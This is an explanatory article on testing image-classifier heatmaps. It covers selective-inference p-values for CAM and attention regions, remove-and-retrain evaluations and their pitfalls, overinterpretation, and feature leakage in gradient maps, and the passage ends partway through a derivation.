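$$H_0: \; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{M}} \mu_i \;=\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}^c|}\sum_{i \notin \mathcal{M}} \mu_i$$

The test statistic is the observed difference between the two averages, divided by its standard deviation:

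$$T(X) = \frac{\eta^\top X}{\sqrt{\eta^\top \Sigma\, \eta}}$$

Here $\eta$ is a list of weights, $1/|\mathcal{M}|$ for each pixel inside the region and $-1/|\mathcal{M}^c|$ for each pixel outside. So far this is the ordinary test, and the correction comes from two conditions. The region has to stay the same, and so does everything about the image that is statistically independent of $T$. The second condition leaves only a line of possible images, one for each value $z$ of the test statistic:

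$$X(z) = a + bz, \qquad b = \frac{\Sigma\eta}{\sqrt{\eta^\top \Sigma\,\eta}}$$

The vector $a$ is the part of the observed image that stays fixed as $z$ changes. If the noise is independent and equally strong in every pixel, increasing $z$ brightens the whole region evenly and darkens everything else evenly. For each $z$, we can give $X(z)$ to the model and check whether it highlights the same pixels as in the observed image. Let $\mathcal{Z}$ be the set of values of $z$ for which it does.

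If we had chosen the region in advance, $z$ would follow a standard normal distribution under the null hypothesis. Given that the model chose it, $z$ follows a truncated normal distribution, which is the same bell curve restricted to $\mathcal{Z}$ and rescaled so that its total probability is 1. The selective p-value is the share of this truncated curve that is at least as extreme as the observed value:

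$$p_{\text{selective}} = P\big(|Z| > |z_{\text{obs}}| \;\big|\; Z \in \mathcal{Z}\big)$$

We can calculate it by hand for the ten brightest pixels. The observed value is $z = 5.85$. Lowering $z$ by 1 darkens each marked pixel by 0.3 and brightens each of the others by 1/30, so the gap between them shrinks by 1/3. Suppose the tenth brightest pixel is 0.06 brighter than the eleventh, a typical gap for 100 pixels. After $z$ has fallen by 0.18, the eleventh pixel overtakes the tenth and the marked region changes. So $\mathcal{Z}$ contains everything above 5.67, and

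$$p_{\text{selective}} = \frac{P(Z > 5.85)}{P(Z > 5.67)} \approx 0.34$$

A value of 5.85 is extraordinary for a standard normal variable, but not for one that we already know to be above 5.67.

If the noise model is right and the null hypothesis is true, the selective p-value falls below 0.05 exactly 5% of the time, even if the network is badly trained. But the test loses power, the probability of detecting a real difference. Suppose the ten marked pixels are on average 4 units brighter than the rest, so that $z = 12$, but the dimmest of them is only 0.06 brighter than the brightest unmarked pixel. Then $\mathcal{Z}$ starts at 11.82 and the selective p-value is about 0.12, which isn't significant. If that gap were 1, the p-value would be about $10^{-14}$. A large selective p-value is therefore weak evidence that the region and its surroundings are alike.

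### Finding the truncation region in a deep network

In the toy example, one subtraction gives $\mathcal{Z}$. For a neural network, $\mathcal{Z}$ can consist of many separate intervals, and finding them takes most of the effort.

Miwa, Le Duy and Takeuchi (2023), in *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region*, solved this for many CNNs. Convolution is linear, and common steps such as setting negative values to zero or taking the maximum of several values are piecewise linear, so each pixel's CAM score consists of straight segments along the line $X(z)$. Their algorithm finds the ends of each segment, solves for the points where the score crosses the threshold, and collects every interval in which the region is unchanged.

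A simpler method also requires every unit in the network to keep the on or off state it had for the original image. This condition, known as over-conditioning, leaves one interval around the observed value. The p-values remain valid, but the test loses power because it excludes other intervals that produce the same region.

Searching the whole line can be slow. In *Bounded P-values in Parametric Programming-based Selective Inference*, Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues (2023) calculate the highest and lowest p-values still possible after each step, so they can stop as soon as both are on the same side of 0.05. In their experiments, this was faster than the full search and had the same power.

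Vision transformers need another approach because their attention scores follow smooth curves. Shiraishi and colleagues move along the line in steps that become smaller when a pixel's score could soon cross the threshold. They prove that, under certain smoothness assumptions, the error in the p-value goes to zero as the minimum step shrinks and the search range grows. But in practice they choose the steps using rules of thumb about how quickly the scores change, which they concede may not hold for every complex transformer.

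### A CAM region against a reference image

Miwa and colleagues tested whether a region that CAM highlights in a patient's brain scan differs from the same region in a healthy person's scan. Their mean null hypothesis is that the region has the same average true brightness in both scans. Their global null hypothesis is that each pixel in the region has the same true brightness in both scans.

The choice of test matters for textured regions. Suppose CAM highlights a zebra's flank and the reference photograph shows a grey donkey in the same place. The black and white stripes could average out to the donkey's grey, so a test of the mean would find no difference. The global test adds up the squared differences between corresponding pixels, so it could detect the stripes. But it would also detect a difference if the reference showed another zebra whose stripes were in slightly different places.

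To measure the false-positive rate, Miwa and colleagues generated 1,000 pairs of pure-noise images at each of four sizes, from 64 to 4,096 pixels. The selective test kept the rate at the intended 5%, but the naive test did not. They then added a bright patch to 256-pixel images, with a strength of one to four times the noise's standard deviation. The selective test detected the patch most often, followed by the over-conditioned version and then the Bonferroni correction.

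### Inside against outside an attention region

The 2024 test compares average brightness inside and outside a vision transformer's attention region, so it needs no reference image. Attention consists of weights that control how much each image patch contributes to the model's internal representation of the others. Shiraishi and colleagues average these weights within each layer and combine them across layers to estimate how much each patch contributes to the final classification. The calculation does not use a class score, so the resulting map for an image is the same whichever label someone wants to explain.

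The experiments used a model trained on 1,000 noise images and 1,000 images with a bright patch in a random place. Each test was then run on 1,000 new noise images per setting. The settings varied in image size (up to 4,096 pixels), network size (53,000 to 12.7 million parameters), and whether the noise in different pixels was correlated. The selective test and the Bonferroni correction kept the false-positive rate at or below 5% in every setting, while the naive and permutation tests did not. The selective test had much higher power than the Bonferroni correction at every patch strength tested.

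Both groups also applied their tests to a public collection of 939 brain scans with tumours and 941 without, and published p-values for individual scans.

| Comparison | Scan | Naive p | Selective p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miwa and colleagues, mean brightness against a reference | No tumour | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| Same | No tumour | 0.00 | 0.78 |
| Same | Tumour | 0.00 | 0.0002 |
| Miwa and colleagues, every pixel against a reference | No tumour | 0.03 | 0.46 |
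| Same | Tumour | 0.00 | 0.0015 |
| Shiraishi and colleagues, inside against outside | No tumour | 0.000 | 0.801 |
| Same | Tumour | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The naive test finds a significant difference in every scan, while the selective test finds one only in the scans with tumours. Both papers describe the small naive p-values for healthy scans as false positives.

That description is questionable, because neither null hypothesis is about tumours. The null hypothesis of the attention test is that the average true brightness inside the region exactly equals the average outside. This is hardly ever true of a real scan, which contains several kinds of tissue and a dark background. The comparison with a reference has a similar problem, because two healthy brains also differ in shape. The naive test may therefore have reached a correct conclusion about brightness for a bad reason. The selective test,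 with its p-value of 0.801, may have had too little power to detect a real difference, as in the example with the gap of 0.06.

The good evidence for the false-positive rate therefore comes from the simulations, where the null hypothesis is true by construction. The scans are encouraging, but there are too few of them to estimate how often the test would mislead a doctor.

### The noise model

The guarantee also assumes that the noise is normal and that its covariance is known. Shiraishi and colleagues tested departures from both assumptions. Estimating the variance from the test image itself did no harm in simulations with independent noise. They also tried five kinds of non-normal noise, all fairly close to normal. The false-positive rate fell below its target with one kind and rose slightly above it with three. With the fifth, a skewed distribution made by adding an exponential variable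 to a normal one, the test seemed to fail to control the rate.

For real images, it's often unclear what counts as noise. Shiraishi and colleagues estimated the noise variance from 100 tumour-free scans, so their estimate may include differences in anatomy between people as well as scanner errors. In a photograph of a zebra, sensor grain is clearly noise, but the texture of the grass could be noise or part of $\mu$. The test concerns the kind of scene in the photograph if we treat the texture as noise, but only this particular photograph if we treat it as part of $\mu$, and almost any two regions of a particular photograph have different averages.

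A statistically significant difference between two regions can mean very little. Splitting a 224-by-224 greyscale photograph into its left third and the rest, without looking at it, involves no selection, so the naive test is valid. If the noise is independent with a standard deviation of 5 grey levels out of 255, the standard error of the difference in means is about 0.05. A true difference of one grey level, which nobody would notice, then gives a $z$ of about 21. The left third of nearly every photograph therefore differs significantly from the rest, and a significant result is no evidence about what the photograph shows.

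### Brightness is not class information

None of the formulas above contain the class label, so even if the noise model is perfect, a small p-value only means that the region differs in brightness from the comparison region. The white fence beside the zebra could easily produce a small p-value, since it is much brighter than the grass.

A test that compares the mean pixel value of the highlighted region with that of the rest of the image can miss a zebra's stripes. If the stripes average out to the same grey as the background, the difference in means is zero and the null hypothesis is true, even though the stripes distinguish a zebra from a horse. The test can also reject the null hypothesis for a region that has no class information.

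The brain scans are a more favourable case because a tumour often differs from healthy tissue in brightness, so the quantity tested is closely related to the class. The same is true of brain waves. Nishino, Shiraishi and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference*, trained a network to recognize a known response to visual stimuli, a positive shift in voltage. They cut each one-second recording from 28 sensors into 280 short segments, used CAM to find the most and least important segments, and compared the average voltage of the two groups. In their examples, the selective p-value was small for a recording with the response and large for one without it, while the naive p-value was small for both. The test confirmed that CAM had found a real shift in a particular recording, but neuroscientists already knew from other research that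 the average voltage separates the two classes.

Even in these favourable cases, a significant difference between the highlighted region and the rest of the image does not show that the classifier relied on that difference. If a method always highlighted bright areas, whatever the classifier had learned, a valid test could find that those areas were brighter than the rest of the image.

### Other features and other comparisons

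The si4onnx software lets users compare a region with the rest of the image, its immediate neighbourhood or a reference image. Users can first apply a linear filter, such as an edge filter, instead of testing raw brightness. The software works with many networks made of piecewise linear steps. Katsuoka and colleagues demonstrate it on a 16-by-16 image of pure noise, for which a CAM region has a naive p-value of 0.093 and a selective p-value of 0.429.

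A linear edge filter mostly doesn't solve the problem with the stripes. A simple one subtracts each pixel from the next, so changes from black to white are positive, changes from white to black are negative, and they cancel when we average them. To measure the strength of the stripes, we would have to square the filter's responses before averaging them. Selective inference can handle some statistics of this kind, such as the squared differences in the global test, though Miwa and colleagues used those only for comparisons with a reference image.

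Applying these methods to ordinary photographs would also take much more computation. The simulated images in the two main studies have at most 4,096 pixels, whereas a common colour input contains about 150,000 numbers. Nishino and colleagues note that the amount of computation grows with the size of the data and the complexity of the network, because there are more segments to search. *Statistical Test for Attention in Transformers for Images and Time Series* (Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues, 2026) extends the attention test to brain-wave recordings, but its image application is again diagnosis from brain scans.

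Chung and Laletin (2026), in *Regularizing Attention Scores with Bootstrapping*, test the attention scores instead of the pixels. They generate an image without structure by drawing every pixel at random from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the original photograph's colour channels. The transformer's attention scores for this image show how high a score can be when there is no structure. Chung and Laletin then set to zero the scores in the original photograph that don't clearly exceed this level. The resulting maps are much sparser, and the method doesn't assume that the important regions are brighter or darker than the rest.

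The evaluation measured how well the method removed attention from a square of noise placed in photographs. But it excluded images in which the square's average score was more than one standard deviation from the value expected for pure noise. It therefore doesn't cover the cases where noise attracts unusually strong attention, which are the most likely to mislead someone. A high score would also show only that a patch received more attention than noise does, which could be true of the white fence as well.

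*Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference* (Hashimoto, Nishino and colleagues, 2026) addresses the question of class information more directly. Hashimoto and colleagues study microscope slides of tissue, which are so large that software cuts them into patches. The network learns from one label per slide, such as "tumour" or "normal", and gives each patch an attention score. They point out that a high score is no evidence that a patch differs from normal tissue, because it may reflect a staining artefact or a bias in the dataset. Pathologists may therefore mistake the highest-scoring patches for tumour tissue.

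The test compares each high-attention patch with a patch of normal tissue. Because normal tissue varies a lot, it finds the normal patches that most resemble the suspicious one in the network's internal representation and uses the most central of these as the reference. Both patches are chosen using the data, so the selective p-value accounts for both choices. In simulations and in tests with handwritten digits, the method kept false positives at the intended rate and had more power than a version that conditions on more than necessary.

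This test uses a class label because every possible reference comes from normal tissue, whereas comparing a region with the rest of its own image uses no label. But it still compares one patch with another. If the laboratory stained the tumour slide more darkly than the normal ones, a healthy patch from that slide could differ significantly from its reference. To separate the effect of the stain from that of the disease, we would have to check whether the difference recurs across many slides and predicts the label.

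## How much class information the highlighted pixels carry on their own

Researchers can test whether highlighted regions predict the label across many images by deleting everything else and checking whether a classifier still identifies the right class. They can also delete the highlighted regions and measure how far accuracy falls. If a classifier can distinguish zebras from horses using only the highlighted part of each photograph, that suggests those parts carry class information, although a classifier can also succeed for reasons that have little to do with what the highlighted pixels show.

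### Why researchers retrain the classifier

The easiest version of the test gives the edited images to the original classifier. But that classifier was trained only on intact photographs, so it may fail even if the remaining pixels are informative. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this effect on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They replaced a random 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour. The accuracy of a CNN trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained from scratch on images edited in the same way reached 63.53%, which shows that most of the class information had survived in the remaining tenth of the pixels.

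Their method, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), works as follows:

1. Train a classifier and compute a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new classifier of the same design from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A steep fall means that the removed pixels carried information that the others lacked.

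Hooker and colleagues also tried ROAR on artificial data with 16 inputs:

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}, \qquad y = (z > 0)$$

Only the first four entries of $a$ are nonzero, so only four inputs carry the signal $z$. The disturbance $\eta$ affects all 16, so the other twelve are suppressors, like the stable wall. When Hooker and colleagues removed the suppressors without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if these inputs were informative. When they retrained the model, accuracy stayed level until they removed the first informative input. The retrained model could cancel $\eta$ without the suppressors by comparing the four informative inputs with each other.

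Retraining doesn't always have this effect. In the stable example, even a new classifier does worse without the wall, but one trained on the wall pixel alone can only guess. Keeping only the highlighted pixels is therefore a better test of whether they carry class information by themselves.

ROAR also tests a different classifier from the one that produced the heatmap. Hooker and colleagues argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original classifier too. But ROAR measures what a network could learn from the pixels, not what the original network used. This makes it less suited to judging whether a heatmap is faithful to the original network, but more useful for finding what is distinctive of a class.

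### Scattered pixels and solid patches

For three common methods, removing the highest-scoring pixels lowered accuracy less than removing random ones. After 90% of the pixels were removed, ImageNet accuracy was 66.75% for the gradient, 68.20% for Integrated Gradients and 70.38% for Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient. Removing the pixels that scored highest under two other methods, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, lowered accuracy far more. Both methods compute heatmaps for 15 copies of the image, each with random noise added. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared scores, and VarGrad takes the variance of the scores.

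Removing the top 90% of pixels leaves the bottom 10%. Hooker and colleagues also trained networks on the top 10% alone, so we can compare the two ends of each ranking on ImageNet. The last column below shows the difference in accuracy between the two.

| Ranking | Top 10% kept | Bottom 10% kept | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.60% | 63.53% | 0.07 |
| Edge detector | 65.79% | 65.94% | −0.15 |
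| Gradient | 67.63% | 66.75% | 0.88 |
| Integrated Gradients | 70.38% | 68.20% | 2.18 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, from gradients | 63.25% | 11.09% | 52.16 |
| VarGrad, from gradients | 53.38% | 10.41% | 42.97 |

With Integrated Gradients, the highest- and lowest-ranked pixels were both more informative than random pixels. One likely reason is that Hooker and colleagues sorted by signed score, which put informative pixels that counted strongly against the class at the bottom. When they squared the scores before sorting, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop all did slightly better than random. The often-quoted result that these methods are worse than random therefore depends partly on how negative scores are handled.

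SmoothGrad-Squared shows the opposite pattern. The tenth of pixels it ranks lowest is nearly useless, but the tenth it ranks highest is no better than a random tenth. The arrangement of the pixels probably explains much of this. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread across the image. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so a random scatter gives a coarse copy of the whole photograph, while a solid patch of the same size shows only one part.

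Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, showed that the arrangement of removed pixels affects accuracy after retraining. They removed half of each image from a set of photographs of 200 bird species. Accuracy after retraining was 70.99% when the removed pixels were scattered at random and 28.15% when they formed one random rectangle. In both cases, they chose the pixels without a heatmap or any other information about the birds or the classifier.

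They then blurred heatmaps from several attribution methods and two simple baselines. Blurring a heatmap can't add information about the classifier, but it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that smoothing one method's maps brought its ROAR results close to those of Grad-CAM, whose maps are naturally smooth.

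Song and colleagues also prove that a heatmap can get a better result by losing all its information about the model. Suppose an image has two pixels, each set by a coin flip, and the first pixel is the label. One heatmap marks whichever pixel the model is said to use, which may be either. Another always marks the first pixel, whatever the model does, so it describes the data correctly but contains no information about the model. The second heatmap gets the better result because removing the first pixel always destroys the label.

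### DiffROAR: the top pixels against the bottom pixels

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, turned the comparison of the two ends into a measure called DiffROAR. They keep the highest-scoring $k$ percent of pixels in every image, set the rest to zero, and train a new network. Then they do the same with the lowest-scoring $k$ percent:

$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy}(\text{top } k) - \text{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k)$$

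A positive value means the highlighted pixels are better evidence of the class than the pixels the method ranks lowest. A random ranking gives zero on average. Both sets contain the same number of pixels, so a difference can't come from their size, though it can still come from how the pixels are arranged.

Shah and colleagues applied the measure to gradient maps, ranking pixels by the absolute value of their gradients, and averaged each result over five runs. They compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training adds small changes that are chosen to make the network fail to the training images, so that the network learns to resist them.

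| Images | Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN: digits from house numbers | Two hidden layers | Positive for every $k$ below 100% | Positive, and about 10 to 30 points higher at $k = 10\%$ |
| Fashion MNIST: clothing | Two hidden layers | No better than random for most $k$ | Positive for every $k$ below 100% |
| CIFAR-10: small photographs in ten classes | ResNet50, a deep CNN | Negative for $k$ below 40% | Generally positive |
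| ImageNet-10: 80,000 photographs in ten broad classes | ResNet18, a smaller CNN | Negative for $k$ below 40% | Generally positive |

The negative values are the most surprising result. They mean that, for ordinary networks on both collections of photographs, the pixels with the largest gradients were worse evidence of the class than those with the smallest. The darkest part of such a map was therefore a better guide to what is distinctive of the class than the brightest part.

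The arrangement of the pixels could account for some of this. If large gradients cluster on one part of an image and small ones are spread over the rest, the pixels with the smallest gradients give a coarse view of the whole scene. Shah and colleagues suggest another explanation, called feature leakage, in which gradients also highlight places that are informative in other images. They test this with planted image content.

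Adversarial training increased DiffROAR on all four collections, and the increase was larger when the network had learned to resist larger changes to the images. So whether a gradient map highlights informative pixels depends on the network's training, even when the images and labels are the same.

### How few pixels a classifier needs

ROAR and DiffROAR start from an existing heatmap. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) instead searched directly for the smallest set of pixels that a classifier needs, which they call a sufficient input subset. These pixels must keep the classifier's confidence in its answer above a threshold, such as 99%, when the average colour replaces all other pixels.

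The search starts from the whole image. At each step, the algorithm masks each remaining pixel in turn, then removes the one whose masking lowers the confidence least. It then restores pixels in reverse order of removal until the confidence reaches the threshold.

A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so the search takes about 525,000 runs of the classifier. A 224-by-224-pixel image would take more than a billion. For ImageNet, Carter and colleagues therefore used gradients to estimate which pixels mattered least and removed many at a time. The resulting subsets are still sufficient, but they may be larger than necessary.

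On CIFAR-10, the average subset at 99% confidence contained less than 5% of the image, or about 50 pixels. On ImageNet, the average subset at 90% confidence contained 9.1%. Many of the ImageNet pixels were near the border of the photograph instead of on the object. The pizza subset was mostly the edge of the plate and the table, the giant panda subset included bamboo, and the traffic light subset consisted of sky.

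Carter and colleagues then kept exactly 5% of the pixels in every CIFAR-10 image and trained new networks on what was left. The results for ResNet18 were:

| Training images | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | 95.2% |
| Intact | Selected 5% | 94.8% |
| Selected 5% | Selected 5% | 95.0% |
| Intact | Random 5% | 10.1% |
| Random 5% | Random 5% | 51.3% |

With ten equally common classes, guessing gives 10% accuracy. On ImageNet, a network trained on only a selected tenth of each image's pixels reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with about 77.5% for a network that used whole images.

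Four people also tried to classify 100 of the CIFAR-10 images. With 5% of the pixels visible, they were right 19.2% of the time, compared with about 94% for people shown intact images. Carter and colleagues suggest that colour helped the participants do better than chance, since blue sky makes an airplane, a ship or a bird more likely. The participants' accuracy rose steadily when 30% and then 50% of the pixels were visible.

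The comparison is somewhat unfair to the people, who got no practice, while the retrained networks had seen tens of thousands of labeled masked images. The networks trained on intact images had no practice either, but the researchers had selected the pixels for those networks. Even so, the result shows that a classifier can classify an image from a region that means nothing to a person.

Carter and colleagues use the term overinterpretation for finding strong evidence for a class in pixels that show nothing recognizable. They argue that the patterns are real regularities of the image collections, because networks trained on them do well on new test images. Adversarial training did not prevent overinterpretation, although it had made gradient maps more informative in Shah and colleagues' experiments. Combining several networks increased the size of the pixel subsets, as did randomly hiding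 pixels during training and testing.

The subsets were also specific to one network. One ResNet18 classified the pixels with 94.8% accuracy, but another ResNet18 with different random starting weights classified the same pixels with only 25.8% accuracy. Networks of other designs could still learn to classify the subsets well when trained on them. Carter and colleagues conclude that the collections contain many alternative patterns and that each network picks up only some of them.

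### When the positions of the pixels reveal the class

New networks may also learn so much from so few pixels because the position of those pixels reveals the class. For example, an attribution method might always highlight the top left corner of a zebra photograph and the bottom right corner of a horse photograph, where both corners contain ordinary grass. If everything else is blacked out, a new classifier can label every photograph correctly from which corner is visible. The position of the grass carries class information because the method chose it using a classifier that had access to the whole animal.

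Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, call this class information leakage. Let $x'$ be the altered image, $M$ the mask that records which pixels someone removed, and $C$ the class. The mutual information $I$ between the altered image and the class, which limits how accurate a retrained network can be, splits into three terms:

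$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

The term $I(C;x' \mid M)$ is the information about the class that the remaining pixel values add once we know the mask, and this is what the test should measure. $I(C;M)$ is the information the mask gives by itself. The subtracted term is the information the mask would still add if we already had the altered image. If a fixed colour fills the holes, we can read the mask off the altered image, so this term is zero and $I(C;M)$ counts in full.

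To measure the leak, Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 masks alone, which are black and white images with no photographic content. It reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from one version of Integrated Gradients, against 85% for a network trained on the full photographs. High accuracy after retraining is poor evidence that the kept pixels are informative, unless we also know how well a network does with the mask alone.

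The same problem could affect the subsets that Carter and colleagues found. They chose the pixels to preserve the class that the original network had predicted from the whole image, so the positions could encode that prediction. Their accuracy figures are what we would expect if the retrained networks had learned to recover the original network's predictions. Across five ResNet18 networks trained on intact images, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.21 points. Across five trained on the same subsets, it was only 0.04 points, and their accuracy was within 0.2 points of the original network's on those subsets. On deliberately corrupted test images, the retrained networks averaged 75.25% and the original network got 75.15%. This isn't proof, since informative pixel values could produce the same agreement, but it weakens the claim that 5% of an image contains nearly everything needed to classify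 it.

Information in the mask isn't always misleading, though. If a heatmap covers a zebra exactly, the mask has the zebra's outline, which shows what zebras look like. We can't tell from the accuracy of a network trained on masks whether it recognized an outline or learned an arbitrary code like the two corners.

Rong and colleagues reduce the leak by making the removed pixels hard to detect. They replace each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, where each direct neighbour counts for 1/6 and each diagonal one for 1/12, and then add a little noise. When neighbouring pixels are missing, they solve for all of them together. With this filling, rankings of eight attribution methods became much more consistent. The correlation between rankings from removing the most important pixels and rankings from removing the least important ones rose from −0.01 to 0.61.

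The filled images look natural enough that retraining changed the rankings little, so Rong and colleagues dropped retraining and named the resulting test ROAD. Researchers still use it to correct for leakage, for example in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026). But smooth maps still have an advantage under ROAD. Song and colleagues found that blurring the maps improved their results in 78 of 81 comparisons.

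### Sufficient regions that look like objects

The pixels that Carter and colleagues found are scattered dots. A newer method, SEAMS, also searches for pixels that preserve a network's output, but produces compact regions that often follow objects. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, optimise a mask $M$ whose values lie between 0 and 1. At each step they build a composite image:

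$$\tilde{x} = M \odot x + M'' \odot x_{\text{dist}} + N \odot x_{\text{blur}}, \qquad M + M'' + N = 1$$

Here $x$ is the original photograph, $x_{\text{dist}}$ is a heavily distorted copy, and $x_{\text{blur}}$ is a blurred copy. The weights $M''$ and $N$ control how much of each copy appears where the mask hides the original. The algorithm adjusts the mask to keep the network's output on the composite close to its output on the original, with a penalty for large masks. It also shifts, crops and recolours the composite at random, so the region has to preserve the output under small changes.

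To compare methods, Trędowicz and colleagues kept each method's top 10% of pixels and filled in the rest with the ROAD procedure. With their method, the average probability of the target class was 74.2% for one vision transformer and 76.3% for another. The best competing method reached 56.4% and 58.9%, and Integrated Gradients reached 51.0% and 49.6%.

These figures describe how particular networks respond without retraining. The search optimises a network's output directly, so it would preserve a wrong answer as readily as a right one. Trędowicz and colleagues also caution that the regions are sufficient only together with the composite. The blurred copy still shows the rough layout and colours of the scene, which can add to the information in a small sharp region.

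They also compared the masks of a vision transformer and a CNN for the same photographs. The two masks shared about 13% of the area that either covered, compared with about 60% for two runs on the same network with different random starting points. The masks therefore differed much more between networks than between runs of the search. If one network relies on a zebra's head and another on its flank, neither region is *the* distinctive part of a zebra, though both may be distinctive.

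### Passing a small crop to another network

Many of these problems disappear if one network selects a square of fixed size and another network, which has never trained on such squares, classifies it. Dallain, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps*, ran this experiment on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, ten from each class. From each photograph they cut out a square of 48 by 48 pixels, 2.1% of the image, around the point where attention was highest in DINO, a vision transformer trained on images without labels. They then gave the square to an existing ResNet-50 trained to classify photographs.

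For comparison, they cut squares at random, from the centre of the image, and where two models of visual salience, GBVS and UNISAL, scored the image highest. GBVS gives high scores to places that stand out in basic properties such as colour and contrast. UNISAL was trained on recordings of where people look. The ResNet-50 was most accurate with DINO's squares, followed by UNISAL's, the central squares, GBVS's and the random ones.

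GBVS beat random choice, so salience carried some information about where to look. But its squares were less useful than the centre of the photograph, which takes no analysis to find and is where photographers tend to put their subject. UNISAL predicts human gaze better than DINO does, yet DINO's squares were easier to classify. So the places that attract the eye only partly overlap with those that help identify an object.

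The design avoids the leak through the mask because all the squares have the same shape, DINO never received the class labels, and the ResNet-50 had no chance to learn a code linking positions to classes. Solid squares also remove the difference between scattered pixels and patches. Because the two networks differ in design and training, the result can't be due to a pattern that only one of them recognizes.

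DINO had one advantage over UNISAL because it was trained on ImageNet photographs, whereas UNISAL used ImageNet only to pretrain part of its network. Dallain and colleagues accept that a gaze model trained on ImageNet might have done as well as DINO. DINO's attention map also doesn't explain the ResNet-50's decision or depend on a class, so the experiment doesn't show that a heatmap for "zebra" would highlight equally useful squares.

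A correct answer also doesn't prove that the square shows the animal. The ResNet-50 could answer "giant panda" for a square of bamboo, because both networks were trained on the same collection of images, in which pandas often appear with bamboo.

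## Experiments with planted image content

In ordinary photographs, nobody knows for certain which pixels distinguish the classes, so some researchers make their own images. They paste in a digit, a shape or a watermark and choose how often it appears with each label, so they know which content carries class information. They can then check whether attribution methods highlight it.

### BlockMNIST

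Shah and colleagues found with DiffROAR that the pixels with the largest gradients can be worse evidence of the class than those with the smallest. To find out why, they built a dataset called BlockMNIST. Each image consists of two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, one above the other. The signal block shows a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The null block shows the same square with diagonal lines whatever the label. Either block is equally likely to be on top. The square has strokes and edges much like those of a digit, so a method can't pick out the digit just by highlighting edges.

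Shah and colleagues trained a ResNet18 and an MLP, a simpler network without convolutions. Both classified 99.99% of the test images correctly, and almost none of their predictions changed when the researchers set every pixel of the null block to zero. Yet the gradient maps highlighted the null block as well as the digit. With adversarially trained networks, the maps highlighted only the digit.

Shah and colleagues suspected that the gradients highlighted the null block because other images have a digit in that place. To test this, they made a second dataset in which the digit is always at the top. The gradients of ordinary networks then highlighted the digit and not the null block. These networks had come to depend on the digit being at the top, and their accuracy fell from 100% to about 55% on images with the digit at the bottom.

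They call this effect feature leakage, meaning that an attribution marks a place that is informative in other images but not in this one. Leakage also appeared when the digits were 2 and 4, 3 and 7, or all ten. The gradients before and after training were uncorrelated, which counts against another possible cause, randomness left over from the start of training.

Like plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, LRP, Guided Backprop, SmoothGrad and occlusion all highlighted the null block in example maps for ordinary networks. They mostly stopped doing so when the digit was always on top, but LRP still marked the null block for the ResNet18. Occlusion measures the effect of covering part of the image, and its heatmap displays the network's score. Covering the null block can change that score a little without changing the label, so the heatmap can still highlight the block.

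### Why gradients leak

A simpler dataset makes the cause easier to see. Suppose an image consists of ten numbers. One of the first five is $+1$ or $-1$, which is also the label, and all the others are zero. The last five are always zero. A classifier can get every label right by adding up the first five numbers:

$$f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$$

The derivative of this sum is 1 for each of the first five numbers, regardless of which one contains the signal, and 0 for the last five. So the gradient marks all five places where the signal could be, not only the one where it is.

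A linear classifier's gradient is the same for every image, so it cannot show where the signal is in a particular one. A neural network's gradient could, but Shah and colleagues prove that it doesn't have to. They consider a network with one hidden layer of unlimited width, trained on a slightly noisy version of the dataset. According to an earlier theorem, if training converges, it converges to a classifier with the largest possible margin. Its least certain correct answer is then as far from the decision boundary as possible for a given total size of the weights. Shah and colleagues show that one such classifier has gradients of equal size in all the places that could hold the signal, and zero elsewhere.

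The main idea of the proof is that, when the sum of the squared weights is limited, equal weights allow a larger margin than uneven ones. Suppose a neuron gives weight 3 to one place and weight 1 to another. The signal appears equally often in both, so giving each a weight of 2 produces the same average response. But this lowers the sum of the squares from 10 to 8, so all the weights can be made larger, which increases the margin. The best neurons therefore give all the possible places equal weight, and the network's output depends only on the sum.

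Adversarial training changes which classifier is best. Suppose the signal is $+1$ in the third place and an attacker can change each number by up to 0.35. The attacker lowers the signal to 0.65 and sets the other four numbers to $-0.35$. The sum is now $0.65 - 1.40 = -0.75$, so the classifier gets the label wrong. A classifier that ignores small values resists this attack:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \big[\max(0,\, 3x_i - 1) - \max(0,\, -3x_i - 1)\big]$$

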